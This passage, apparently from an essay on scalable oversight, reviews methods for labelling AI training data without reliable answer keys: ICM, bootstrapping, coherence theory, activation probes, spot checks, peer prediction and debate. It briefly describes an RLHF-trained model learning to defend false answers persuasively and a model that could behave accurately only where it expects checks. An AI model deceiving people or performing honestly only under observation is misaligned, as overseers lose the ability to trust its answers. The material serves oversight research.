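They tested ICM with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The tasks were to recognize true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), to check solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses (Alpaca), and to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. The table shows accuracy after training on different labels:

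| Task | ICM labels | Correct or human labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct) | 81.9% |
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct) | 75.1% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (one annotator per pair) | 65.2% |
| Blog posts | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct) | 77.0% |

On the blog posts, human annotators were right only about 60% of the time, so the model had an ability that their labels could not have taught it. For Alpaca, "accuracy" means agreement with the majority of four annotators, because nobody has a correct answer to which response is better.

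ICM also seems to avoid the problem of swapped labels more easily than most peer-prediction rules. A pretrained model has already learned how the words "true" and "false" are used, so it assigns a lower probability to a set of labels when every label is reversed. This protection comes from pretraining rather than from the comparison of labels.

ICM can find only distinctions that the model already makes. Wen and colleagues tested this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no information about this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing.

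### An assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues then used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They labelled 5,000 pairs of responses by which was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". For such long texts, they replaced the search with a faster version, which trains the model on part of the data, uses it to relabel the rest, and repeats. They trained a reward model on the resulting labels and used it for reinforcement learning on 250,000 attempts at tasks in mathematics, coding and following instructions.

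A second assistant went through the same reinforcement learning, but its reward model was based on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products. The two assistants performed about equally well on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

The judge in this comparison was a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, so its preferences may resemble those of the Sonnet model that produced the labels. Wen and colleagues tested the two Sonnet reward models on a standard set of comparisons with known answers, and the one trained on 5,000 human labels was better on average. On two of the harder parts, it was 66% accurate, while most of the others did little better than chance. But the ICM reward model beat one trained on only 512 human labels by 6%. That advantage matters most for difficult tasks, where expert labels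 are scarce.

People still had a part in the training. They chose the words "helpful, harmless, and honest", and Wen and colleagues say that people would have to check whether a model interprets such instructions as intended.

### How much of the method is necessary

ICM's results were easier to match than they first appeared. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues compared ICM with simpler methods in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*. Showing a model two examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labeled ones. The random labels carried no information, but the examples showed the model what kind of task it had to do.

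Bootstrapping uses the model's own predictions as examples for its next round of predictions. Shrivastava and colleagues combined it with the ban on contradictions and closed 83–100% of the gap. After fine-tuning, the combination closed 91–99% of the gap between the untrained model and one trained on correct labels.

Some of the original gap came from an unnecessary space at the end of Wen and colleagues' prompt. Llama models tend to predict a number after such a space. Removing it improved the results obtained without ICM, particularly those with randomly labelled examples.

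The contradiction rule for TruthfulQA also used information from the answer key. One question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its country's government, and the possible answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four are false according to the key, so the rule required the model to give them all the same label. A model that correctly labeled London as false would therefore label the other three correctly, even if it had no information about them. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the rule to make their results comparable, but a developer without an answer key could not use it.

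They also had trouble reproducing ICM itself, even with the original code and settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. The search was also slow, because the model had to re-evaluate all the existing labels each time it added a new one. Labelling 256 examples with the larger Llama model took hours on four powerful processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

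More training data widened the accuracy gap between models trained on correct labels and models trained on their own labels. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 to 30,000 examples, accuracy with correct labels rose by about 10 points. Accuracy with the simpler methods mostly stayed the same, and with some it fell to 50–55%. They did not test ICM on the larger sets. They suggest that training on many correct labels teaches a model something new, which methods that only draw out existing knowledge cannot do.

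### Why coherent answers are sometimes right

Tianyi Qiu, who led the peer prediction experiments in the previous section, has also worked on a theory of why such methods succeed. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all of them together. This is calculated one answer at a time, using the probability of each answer given the earlier ones. ICM's measure is similar but uses the probability of each answer given all the others. Debate, in which two copies of a model repeatedly respond to each other's arguments, also fits the framework, and bootstrapping fits it approximately.

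Their example is about which sauces a person eats with burgers and with fries. There is a 30% chance that the answer to both questions is mayonnaise. Otherwise, neither answer is mayonnaise, and the four remaining combinations each have a 17.5% chance. Mayonnaise is therefore the least likely answer to either question alone (30%, compared with 35% for each alternative), but giving it for both produces the most coherent pair. Choosing the most common answer to each question separately would miss this pair.

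The example also shows a drawback that Qiu and colleagues do not discuss. The coherent pair is more likely than any other pair to have both answers right, but each of its answers has only a 30% chance of being right. Choosing mustard for the burger and ketchup for the fries would give more correct answers on average, since each has a 35% chance.

Coherence can help because a set of answers that follows a pattern takes fewer bits to describe than one full of exceptions. Statisticians often penalize complicated explanations in this way, a technique known as regularization, because a complicated explanation can fit the available data by accident. Qiu and colleagues prove that if N randomly chosen questions have known answers, then with probability 1 − δ the accuracy on those questions differs from the accuracy on all questions by at most

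√[ (−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N ],

where χ is the coherence, measured in bits and never above zero. With 1,000 known answers and δ = 0.05, a set of answers that takes 10 bits to describe stays within about 11 percentage points. For one that takes 100 bits, the limit is 32 points.

This formula needs an answer key for N questions. Without one, coherent answers could all be wrong, and the theorem would not rule this out. Qiu and colleagues argue that pretraining takes the place of labels, because a pretrained model has already learned from a large amount of text. They prove that a lower bound on accuracy is highest when the starting model's probabilities are closest to the process that generates the right answers. They caution that this doesn't show that coherence works better in practice than other forms of regularization. The claim that coherence alone can replace known answers remains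 a conjecture.

Under their theory, the result therefore depends on what the model learned from its training text. If most of that text repeats a misconception, the model may score false answers as more coherent than true ones.

In a small experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 maths problems, using its other answers as examples. Accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds. The best round in each run averaged 46%, but nobody could have identified it without the correct answers. Early versions sometimes collapsed, so the researchers mixed in answers based on the model's original context to limit how far it drifted. On 200 new problems, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%.

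### Consistent answers to a different question

A set of labels can be perfectly consistent without reflecting which statements are true. Suppose a model has to judge whether political statements are true but sorts them into left-wing and right-wing instead. Each label would help to predict the others, and forbidding contradictions might not reveal the mistake. Annotators who all judge answers by their length create a similar problem.

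In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens. They argue that the usual test sets are too easy because truth is the most noticeable difference between the examples, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. They built test sets that lacked each of these features.

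The researchers used bootstrapping instead of ICM, along with methods that read a model's internal activity. One, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in that activity that gives a statement and its opposite confident, opposite values. A related method uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which such pairs differ most. The researchers also trained a detector on an easy task with known answers, deciding which of two numbers is larger, and applied it to the harder tasks.

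For the two command tests in the table, the score is the chance that a method rates a safe sequence of computer commands above a malicious one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Test | Methods | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, with a professor's opinion added | Most | Accuracy fell by more than 10 points |
| Maths, with extra punctuation | Most | Accuracy changed by less than 5 points |
| Maths, with the tense changed | Most | Accuracy changed by less than 2 points |
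| Are these political statements factually correct? | All except PCA ensembles | Labels matched political leaning better than fact |
| Are these comments sexually explicit? | All except bootstrapping | Labels matched toxicity about as well or better |
| Commands, with 99–100% safe training examples | All except the easy-task detector | At most 0.75 |
| Same commands | Easy-task detector | 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, 0.67 with 8 billion |

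The professor agreed with a randomly chosen solution, so the opinion did not indicate which answer was right. But it was apparently more prominent to the model than correctness. Prompting the model to judge facts or sexual explicitness usually did not help either.

Unbalanced data had less predictable effects. When all the training solutions to maths problems were correct, CCS and PCA did much worse than with a balanced set. When all were incorrect, they did as well or better, which surprised the researchers. The command test is closer to how a developer might use such a method, because most of the code an AI system writes will probably be harmless and the developer wants to find the rare exceptions.

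To test the methods on questions without a correct answer, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give confident scores to the maths and intermediate ones to the opinions. Some methods were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones, but all gave the opinions scores nearly as confident as those for the maths. On a measure where 50% means no difference in confidence and 100% is ideal, no method reached 60%.

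These tests probably overstate how well some of the methods work. CCS and PCA each find a direction but do not identify which end of it means "true", so the researchers used the answer key to choose the better end. A developer without an answer key would face the problem of swapped labels again. On the other hand, some of the test sets are artificial, and Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that fine-tune the whole model.

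Each failure would be hard to notice in practice. A developer who uses such a method because nobody can check the answers will not see accuracy fall, and the labels will look as consistent as before.

### Errors that several answers share

Agreement between models is evidence of truth only to the extent that their mistakes are independent. Suppose two models each answer 20% of yes-or-no questions wrongly. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68% of the questions and are right on 94% of those. If they are both wrong on 12% of the questions instead of 4%, they agree on 84% but are right on only 86% of those. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree every time and are right 80% of the time. A developer who sees agreement increase therefore cannot tell whether the models have become more accurate or now make the same mistakes more often.

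When a model has learned something false, its samples on that question are close to the last case. BTS can correct for a temporary influence, such as a user's opinion, because the samples' own reasoning still differs from it. BTS can't correct for an error that nearly all the samples share.

Models from different companies can share errors too. On Alpaca, a Llama model trained on GPT-4o's labels was almost exactly as accurate as one trained on individual annotators' labels. Wen and colleagues suggest that the human labels used to train GPT-4o may limit its judgement. If so, other models trained on human labels may have the same limits, and some of their agreement would reflect what annotators tend to approve.

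### Two attempted remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried to make these methods more reliable by combining 128 or 256 detectors, each a direction in the model's internal activity. Even if the most noticeable feature is political leaning, one of the others might be truth. In some versions, they reversed any direction that disagreed with the rest on more than half of the examples. Combining directions worked best on the political statements, where ensembles of PCA directions were the only methods whose labels matched factual correctness better than political leaning. But an ensemble weighted by consensus can still go wrong if most of its members respond to the same misleading feature.

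Their other remedy was to add number comparisons, an easy task with known answers. One version trained a detector to do well on the comparisons while also giving consistent answers on the harder, unlabelled task. Another used an ensemble and gave more weight to the members that did well on the comparisons. They hoped that the easy task would show which feature the developer meant by "true", and that the unlabelled examples would help the detector apply it to the harder material.

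Both remedies sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. All the combined methods were still too confident about political opinions, and one ensemble weighted by the easy task was also worse at recognizing correct maths. On the commands, no combined method scored above 0.75 when nearly all the training examples were safe. The detector trained only on number comparisons had scored 0.87 with the larger model, so adding the unlabelled commands seems to have reduced the benefit of the known answers.

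## Adding a limited amount of checking

A few known answers can help a company that pays annotators, as they helped the detector trained on number comparisons. If the company can't afford to check every label, it can have a specialist check some of them. The cost depends on which labels the specialist checks and on what the company pays for a correct label.

### Random checks

Suppose an annotator values the effort of reading an answer at 10 cents. A specialist checks a random 10% of the answers after the labels are in, and the company pays a bonus for each correct label among them. An annotator who always says "sound" without reading is right 80% of the time. One who reads recognizes 90% of the sound answers and 60% of the flawed ones, so she is right 84% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6). Reading raises her accuracy by only 4 percentage points, so a bonus of B dollars gives her an expected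 gain of 0.10 × 0.04 × B = 0.004B per answer. The bonus has to be at least $25 to cover the 10 cents.

This is an expensive way to buy 10 cents' worth of effort, because an annotator who reads earns an average of $2.10 per answer and one who never reads still earns $2.00. Checking fewer answers doesn't change these averages if the company raises the bonus to match. If it checked only 1% of answers, for example, the bonus would have to be $250.

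Checks work much better if half the checked answers are flawed. Always saying "sound" is then correct for only 50% of them, while reading them leads to the correct judgment 75% of the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6). The gain from reading is 0.10 × 0.25 × B = 0.025B per answer, so a $4 bonus is enough to make reading worthwhile.

The company doesn't know in advance which answers are flawed, so it would have to plant flawed ones or reuse those that earlier checks found. It could also keep checking at random and pay more for the rarer label. Liu and Chen show that when the truth is available, a payment for correct labels gives annotators a strict reason to be honest if it is inversely proportional to how common each true answer is. With 80% of answers sound, a correct "flawed" label should earn four times as much as a correct "sound" one:

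| What the company checks | Bonus for a correct label | Average pay per answer if she reads | Average pay if she always says "sound" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 10% | $25 | $2.10 | $2.00 |
| 10%, half of them flawed | $4 | $0.30 | $0.20 |
| A random 10% | $2.50 for "sound", $10 for "flawed" | $0.30 | $0.20 |

Under either of the cheaper schemes, an annotator does best by saying "flawed" whenever she thinks the chance of a flaw is above 20%, so her label means that the answer seems worse than average, as it does under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. If a company wants to know how likely a flaw is, it can ask for probabilities and score those given for the checked answers with a proper scoring rule.

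Unlike peer scoring, these checks give an annotator a reason to read regardless of what her colleagues do. But they depend on the specialist being right. Suppose he misses a fifth of the flaws and the company pays the same bonus for matching him on either label. If an annotator finds a possible flaw and thinks there is a 60% chance that it is real, she expects him to confirm it only 48% of the time, so she is more likely to get the bonus if she hides it.

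Liu and Chen's surrogate scoring rules can correct for this if the company knows how often the specialist is wrong. When he says "sound", the company gives annotators 1 point for answering "sound" and nothing for "flawed". When he says "flawed", it gives them 1.25 points for answering "flawed" and deducts 0.25 for "sound". Annotators then average 0.84 points if they read and 0.80 if they always answer "sound", the same as with a perfect answer key. The correction assumes the specialist and the annotators make independent mistakes, so it fails if he tends to miss the same flaws as they do.

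### How many checks peer scoring is worth

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, propose measuring peer scoring rules by the amount of checking they are equivalent to. A rule has a spot check equivalence of 50% if it motivates annotators as effectively as comparing half of their labels with the truth.

Xu and colleagues simulated 50 annotators who labelled 500 tasks, with five annotators on each task and four possible labels. The error rates came from real workers on Mechanical Turk, who chose the right label between 67% and 87% of the time, depending on the true label. The simulated annotators could reduce their effort by guessing at random on some tasks. The company ranked them by score and paid each one according to how many others she beat. The researchers then calculated how much the company would have to pay to sustain a given level of effort.

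When annotators judged 60% of the tasks properly and guessed on the rest, correlated agreement performed slightly worse than checking half the tasks. Output agreement and the Peer Truth Serum performed better than checking 60%. The determinant score did badly because it was very noisy. All the peer-scoring rules performed poorly when effort was low, since an annotator's score depended mostly on her peers' guesses. Giving each annotator more tasks improved correlated agreement, which relies on estimating which labels tend to occur together. It did not improve output agreement.

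Output agreement did well partly because of the experiment's design. The simulated annotators always reported what they saw, and each of the four labels was correct for between 20% and 32% of the tasks. In the annotation example, where 80% of answers are sound, output agreement rewards annotators for hiding flaws.

The results seem to contradict Gao and colleagues, who argued that peer prediction makes things worse for a company that can check some answers. Xu and colleagues trace the disagreement to three assumptions, including two about payment. Gao and colleagues fix the payment for a checked answer, so the company can't make up for fewer checks with a larger bonus. They also add up payments task by task, while Xu and colleagues pay by rank, which usually motivates effort more cheaply.

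The most important difference between the two papers is what they assume happens when no annotator makes an effort. Xu and colleagues assume that the annotators guess independently, so their labels rarely match. Gao and colleagues assume that they all notice the same easily observed signal and agree perfectly. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this could be a very strong objection, because judging whether an AI answer sounds authoritative is much easier than judging whether it is true. Their figures of 50% and 60% therefore apply only where careless annotators have no such signal to agree on.

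A company can estimate the equivalence for its own data, even without known answers. It replaces some of an annotator's labels with random ones and measures how far her score falls, relative to the usual spread of scores. In the simulations, this measure predicted how much the company would have to pay. But the test has to imitate the way annotators cut corners. If they choose labels by length and the company tests with random labels, it will conclude that its scoring rule penalizes carelessness when the rule rewards it.

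### Questions with known answers

A company can mix in questions it already knows the answers to instead of checking new answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* sets two requirements for such questions in preference data. Their answers should be certain, since careful people disagree about unclear pairs. They should also look like the other questions, so that annotators treat them the same way.

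The paper proposes using a reward model to find pairs where one response is clearly better, and then having experts review them. On most of six preference data sets, the model's choices matched the existing labels more than 90% of the time for the 10% of pairs where its confidence was highest. However, a pair with an obvious answer may need only a quick look, so an annotator could pass the checks without reading the harder pairs properly.

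The researchers recruited 90 people on Prolific and asked each to choose the safer response in nine pairs. Two of the pairs decided whether the person earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, these were ordinary-looking pairs with certain answers. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select, as in many survey attention checks. The table shows accuracy on the other seven pairs:

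| Type of check | People who passed | People who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden question with a certain answer | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The hidden questions separated careful from careless annotators better, with a gap of 11 points compared with 7. But 11 points is less than one pair out of seven, and the groups were small. Everyone could earn a bonus, so the experiment doesn't show how much more carefully the bonus made people work.

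The paper's theory also predicts that annotators will adapt to a fixed pass mark. As the number of checks grows, luck matters less, and an annotator can safely reduce her effort until she is just above the mark. The company therefore has to set the mark according to the effort it wants, because adding more checks won't make up for a low mark.

### A later forecaster in place of the truth

Sometimes a company has no specialist but can ask many people in turn. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* uses the last of them in place of an answer key. Each forecaster sees all the earlier forecasts and states a probability. After every forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecaster has seen everyone else's forecasts, so she should be better informed than any of them. If her forecast is r, someone who moved the market's forecast from p to q receives

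r log(q / p) + (1 − r) log((1 − q) / (1 − p)).

This is positive if the change brought the market closer to the last forecast, and negative if it took the market further away.

Forecasters may try to influence the person who determines their pay. In the annotation example, the market opens with an 80% chance that the answer is sound. Suppose the first annotator judges it sound and only one colleague follows her. She expects 0.04 points for honestly saying 90%. If she pretends to have found a flaw and says 40%, her colleague believes her and lowers his own forecast, so she expects 0.16 points. If a second colleague follows and his forecast determines her pay, the two later judgements usually undo the effect of her lie, and she expects to lose 0.01 points by it.

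The market therefore scores only forecasters who have at least k successors, and pays the last k a flat fee. The paper gives a formula for a k that guarantees honesty after any sequence of earlier forecasts. With the figures from the annotation example, k is 23. Fewer successors may be enough in practice, as the two colleagues showed, but a company that wanted the guarantee would need dozens of people to read every answer. To score an average of 20 annotators, it would have to ask an average of 43. No annotator would know in advance whether she was among the last 23, and each would have a 58% chance of being scored.

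If everyone repeats the current forecast, nobody improves on it and everyone earns only the flat fee. The company can also place k trusted people at the end. The forecasters just before them then have good reason to be honest, which gives those before them the same reason, and so on back to the first. This turns the market into a form of checking in which the trusted people must report their own judgement honestly but don't need to know the truth.

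The proof assumes a common prior and independent mistakes, and it ignores the effort participants must make. The paper leaves tests with real people to future work. Lehmann calls the name a misnomer, because the method is peer prediction carried out in sequence. He is more sceptical of ordinary markets that pay out at their own final price, which he compares to a bubble with no underlying value. One market on whether published experiments would replicate predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, and the researchers paid the traders at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. Lehmann points out that this is no evidence for self-resolving markets, since the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results.

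### Paying for explanations

Osipov and Osipov's example of three hypotheses showed that experts' probabilities don't reveal how much of their evidence overlaps. In *Tell Me Why*, Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025) model explanations as a way to separate shared evidence from new evidence.

In their model, ρ measures how much any two experts' evidence overlaps. Without explanations, t experts together move the log-odds toward the truth, on average, t / (1 + (t − 1)ρ) times as far as one expert would. For ten experts with an overlap of one half, this is 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8 times as far. With explanations, the same ten experts move the log-odds between 2.0 and almost 5.5 times as far, depending on how quickly later experts run out of new things to add. Explanations make no difference if the experts' evidence doesn't overlap at all or overlaps completely.

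Writing an explanation takes effort, and an expert who is paid for her forecast has no reason to make it. Srinivasan and colleagues' mechanism adds a supervisor, and works as follows:

1. Experts arrive one at a time and see all the earlier reports. Each submits a probability and, if she chooses, an explanation.
2. The supervisor reads the report and states an updated probability. If the report has no explanation, the supervisor leaves the probability unchanged.
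3. When the truth is known, the supervisor earns a logarithmic score for each probability stated along the way. Each expert earns the improvement in that score that followed her report.

The mechanism works only if the supervisor commits to ignoring unexplained reports, so that a forecast without an explanation earns nothing. Otherwise, the supervisor would believe an honest expert's forecast even without an explanation, and the expert would earn the same without writing one. The supervisor has a reason to make this commitment because explanations help later experts give better forecasts. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, with this commitment, honest forecasts and explanations are an equilibrium as long as the payments cover the effort of writing.

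The guarantee is weaker for explanations than for forecasts. An expert who believes an event is 70% likely can give any explanation that would justify 70%, even a false one, and earn the same as she would for her real reasons. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest also paying her based on how accurate the supervisor is later, since only her real reasons help the experts who follow.

When there is no ground truth, Srinivasan and colleagues' version borrows from the self-resolving market. The person who wants the answer acts as the supervisor, and the process stops at random. Experts earn more the further they moved her toward her final belief, which stands in for the truth. They argue that misleading explanations are unlikely to last, because later experts can correct them. They also suggest that a language model, which would not need to be paid, could be the supervisor. They haven't tested either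 version in an experiment.

This version rewards explanations for staying persuasive, so a false one gets the same reward as a true one if no later expert can spot the error. Wen and colleagues showed the risk when they trained a question-answering model with RLHF and it learned to defend false answers convincingly.

### Explanations and debate as partial checks

An explanation can also make an annotator's judgment easier to check. To verify the label "flawed", a specialist may have to read the whole answer. If the annotator writes that the third paragraph gives the wrong date, the specialist only has to look up the date.

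Suppose the company asks annotators to point out each flaw, has the specialist check every passage they name, and pays only for real flaws. An annotator who reads the answers finds a real flaw in 12% of them (0.2 × 0.6), so a payment of about 83 cents per flaw covers the reading cost of 10 cents per answer. Someone who judges answers by their length earns nothing, because she can't say what is wrong with them. The specialist has to check passages from 20% of the answers, the 12% with real flaws and another 8% that are sound but that honest annotators flag by mistake. The company would also need a small fine for false alarms to discourage wild guesses.

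Pointing to a passage can't prove that an answer is sound, because a flaw might be somewhere else. In debate, one AI system therefore defends the answer while another looks for flaws in it, and a judge who couldn't have settled the question alone decides between them. Each system earns a reward if the judge takes its side. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that such exchanges could provide training rewards for AI systems. They describe their mechanism as closest in spirit to a 2020 proposal by Evan Hubinger, in which an AI system tries to change a person's belief as much as possible.

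Debate helps only if the judge is better at recognizing real objections than at finding flaws alone, and isn't too easily misled by false objections. Suppose 80% of answers are sound, and an annotator reading alone judges 84% of answers correctly. She then judges debates in which the attacker always raises an objection, whether or not the answer has a flaw, and she accepts 90% of the real objections. If she also accepts 10% of the false ones, her accuracy rises to 90%, but if she accepts 20% of them, it falls to 82%. The break-even point is 17.5%. Her resistance to false objections matters most because she sees four times as many of them as real ones.

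The rewards in a debate still depend on what the judge believes. If she can't follow the disputed step even after both sides have explained it, the more persuasive system wins. The company can have a specialist check some of her verdicts, but only on disputes the specialist can settle.

### Answers that nobody checks

An annotator who can tell which questions the company will check has no financial reason to read the others. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns that check questions from a small pool can come up repeatedly, and workers then flag them.

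Suppose 10% of the answers come from such a pool, half of those are flawed, and annotators get a $4 bonus for each one they label correctly. An annotator who reads everything earns an average of 30 cents per answer for 10 cents' worth of effort, which leaves her 20 cents. One who recognizes the planted answers and reads only those earns the same 30 cents for one cent's worth of effort, which leaves her 29. The company sees 75% accuracy on its checks in both cases, but in the second, nobody has read the other 90% of the answers.

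The company can prevent this by waiting until the labels are in to choose which answers to check, because annotators can't recognize a choice it hasn't made yet. This costs more, since the specialist has to examine new answers each time. It also fails if annotators can predict which answers he can't judge. If half the answers are too technical for him and the company leaves those out of the bonus scheme, annotators earn nothing by reading them, however large the bonus is. They can label all the technical answers "sound" and still label 84% of the answers he checks correctly.

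A trained model could develop the same split without planning it. Training on checked questions rewards accuracy only where somebody can check, so it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest model.

A company can test for such a split by hiring a better specialist to check a few of the technical answers without warning. If accuracy is much lower on those than on the routine checks, the routine checks have made the answers look more accurate than they are. But the technical answers may be harder, so a gap doesn't prove that anyone stopped reading. The company still can't test answers that are too difficult for the better specialist.
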